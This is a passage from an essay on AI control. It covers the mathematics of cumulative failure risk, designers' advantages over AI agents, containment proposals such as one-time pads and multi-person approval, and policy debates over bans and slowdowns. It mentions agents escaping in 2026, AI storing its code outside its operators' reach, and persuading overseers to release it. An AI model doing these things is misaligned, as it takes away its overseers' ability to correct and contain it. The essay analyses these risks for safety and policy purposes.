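so the chance of failure over all time is slightly under 2 per cent. The risk never reaches zero, yet the system will probably never fail. In general, if no single year brings certain failure, there is some chance of lasting forever exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. (Each yearly risk here is the chance of failing in that year after surviving all the earlier ones.)

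| Yearly risk | Failure within 10 years | Failure within 100 years | Failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain |
| 0.01%, then twice as much each year | 9.9% | Certain | Certain |

In the third row failure is certain eventually, but the chance reaches one half only after about 10^30 years, so that certainty can have almost no practical importance. The last row is more worrying because its risk keeps doubling. The risk starts a hundred times lower than the constant risk in the first row, but after ten years the two systems are about equally likely to have failed, and by the fifteenth year the system in the last row is certain to have failed. After ten years without an accident, its overseers would still have very little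 evidence about which row described their system.

The risk of failure can plausibly fall over time for a system that stays the same, because its operators find and repair weaknesses, and each year without a failure is some evidence that the remaining weaknesses are rare. But Yampolskiy is talking about systems that change. In a 2024 remark quoted in *designing for perpetual control*, he says developers are promising a device that will always guarantee "that the new iteration is just as safe" as the last. If each new version is better at finding weaknesses while its overseers are no better at removing them, the risk will probably rise.

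Developers would therefore have to demonstrate, rather than assume, that the risk from a system is falling while its abilities keep growing. If they stopped increasing the system's abilities and kept improving its safeguards, a rising risk could level off or start to fall.

### The advantages of designing the system

People who believe that control is possible usually argue from the fact that humans build the system. Yampolskiy quotes several of them, including Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who argue that designers can choose an AI's goals and that greater intelligence is no threat if the AI uses it only to help people. Tobias Baumann adds that designers can also set the AI's internal structure and its contact with the outside world, and that they need only one approach that works.

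A company can control an AI agent in ways that mostly wouldn't work with an employee. It can run the agent on hardware it owns, withhold any file, repeat the same test a thousand times, and restore an earlier version if the current one misbehaves. Its ability to inspect the agent is more limited. Yampolskiy says that researchers can sometimes find one part of a neural network that responds to faces, for example, but that this reveals little about how the whole network makes decisions. Restoring an earlier version also has a limit, because a system with outside access could already have stored part of its code elsewhere.

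In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, an article about their RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building safeguards on limits that intelligence can't overcome. In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange messages without an AI called AIvan reading them. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so AIvan couldn't tell which one is right even if it were a million times more intelligent.

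That protection works only for information the AI doesn't already have. The company gives its agent the contracts to read, so encryption can't hide them from the agent. The one-time pad also fails if Bob keeps his key on a computer that AIvan can search.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that containment safeguards could "deny, delay, and expose" harmful actions, giving people time to respond, though they don't claim that perfect containment is possible. They recognise that an AI might persuade someone to let it out, but they think the attempt might fail and would risk detection. To guard against persuasion, they propose requiring several people to approve an important action. This adds little protection if all of them believe the same false emergency, so it helps most when each would need a different argument to be persuaded.

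Yampolskiy agrees that confinement delays a loss of control, but he thinks it will eventually fail because a confined system can influence people through the output they read. He also warns that a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous during testing, before developers have decided whether to release it.

The designers' advantages help only to the extent that people use them. OpenAI had these advantages in July 2026, and its agents still escaped, even though they weren't superintelligent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and that anyone making a claim about control has to state who has it and at what level.

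The advantages can also disappear over time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses several points at which people might still intervene after a superintelligence exists. The system may depend on people for resources, and they may refuse to automate the whole economy or to give it access to weapons. They may also be able to shut it down. But the system might get access to weapons by hacking, and an economy that depends on it would be hard to run without it. People would have to preserve these options while the system was useful and seemed harmless, which is when they would be most tempted to give them up.

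### What people conclude for policy

Yampolskiy has come to favor stricter limits on AI. In 2020 he wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and suggested combining many narrow AI services instead of building one powerful general system. By September 2026 he had told The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that the ban on general superintelligence must be permanent. He would still allow narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold.

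A permanent ban makes sense if no safeguard could ever be good enough, but Yampolskiy's arguments don't establish that. A ban would also have to specify which systems it covers. The company's agent is already more general than a protein-folding program but far from a superintelligence. Yampolskiy says that not building something is easy, but he accepts that a company which stops alone will expect its competitors to continue, so he wants the United States and China to pressure all of them. He thinks both governments have a selfish reason to agree, because neither would remain in charge after creating something more capable than all of humanity.

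Others want to slow development while assurance improves. Yampolskiy mentions a letter in which perhaps 1,200 workers at leading AI companies asked the government to make a slowdown possible. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment.

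Slowing down helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk. If each new generation of models arrives a year later, developers have another year to test safeguards on the current one and fix what fails. If Yampolskiy is right that every safeguard must fail, the delay only postpones the disaster. A slowdown is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks control is possible but nobody can yet show it.

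Opponents of a slowdown have different reasons. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can stop voluntarily, but it gives no assurance about companies that don't. In the same month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

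A government or company could also continue and accept a stated residual risk, as regulators do with aircraft. This is consistent with the mathematics, which rules out certainty but not a low probability of failure. But someone has to state the number and support it, and AI companies' safety frameworks have so far been vague about how much risk the companies would accept. The number would also have to be extremely small. With about eight billion people alive, even a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million deaths on average. A developer that accepted a risk of extinction would also be accepting it for everyone else, whereas most of the loss from the 2 per cent chance of a leak would fall on the company that accepted it.
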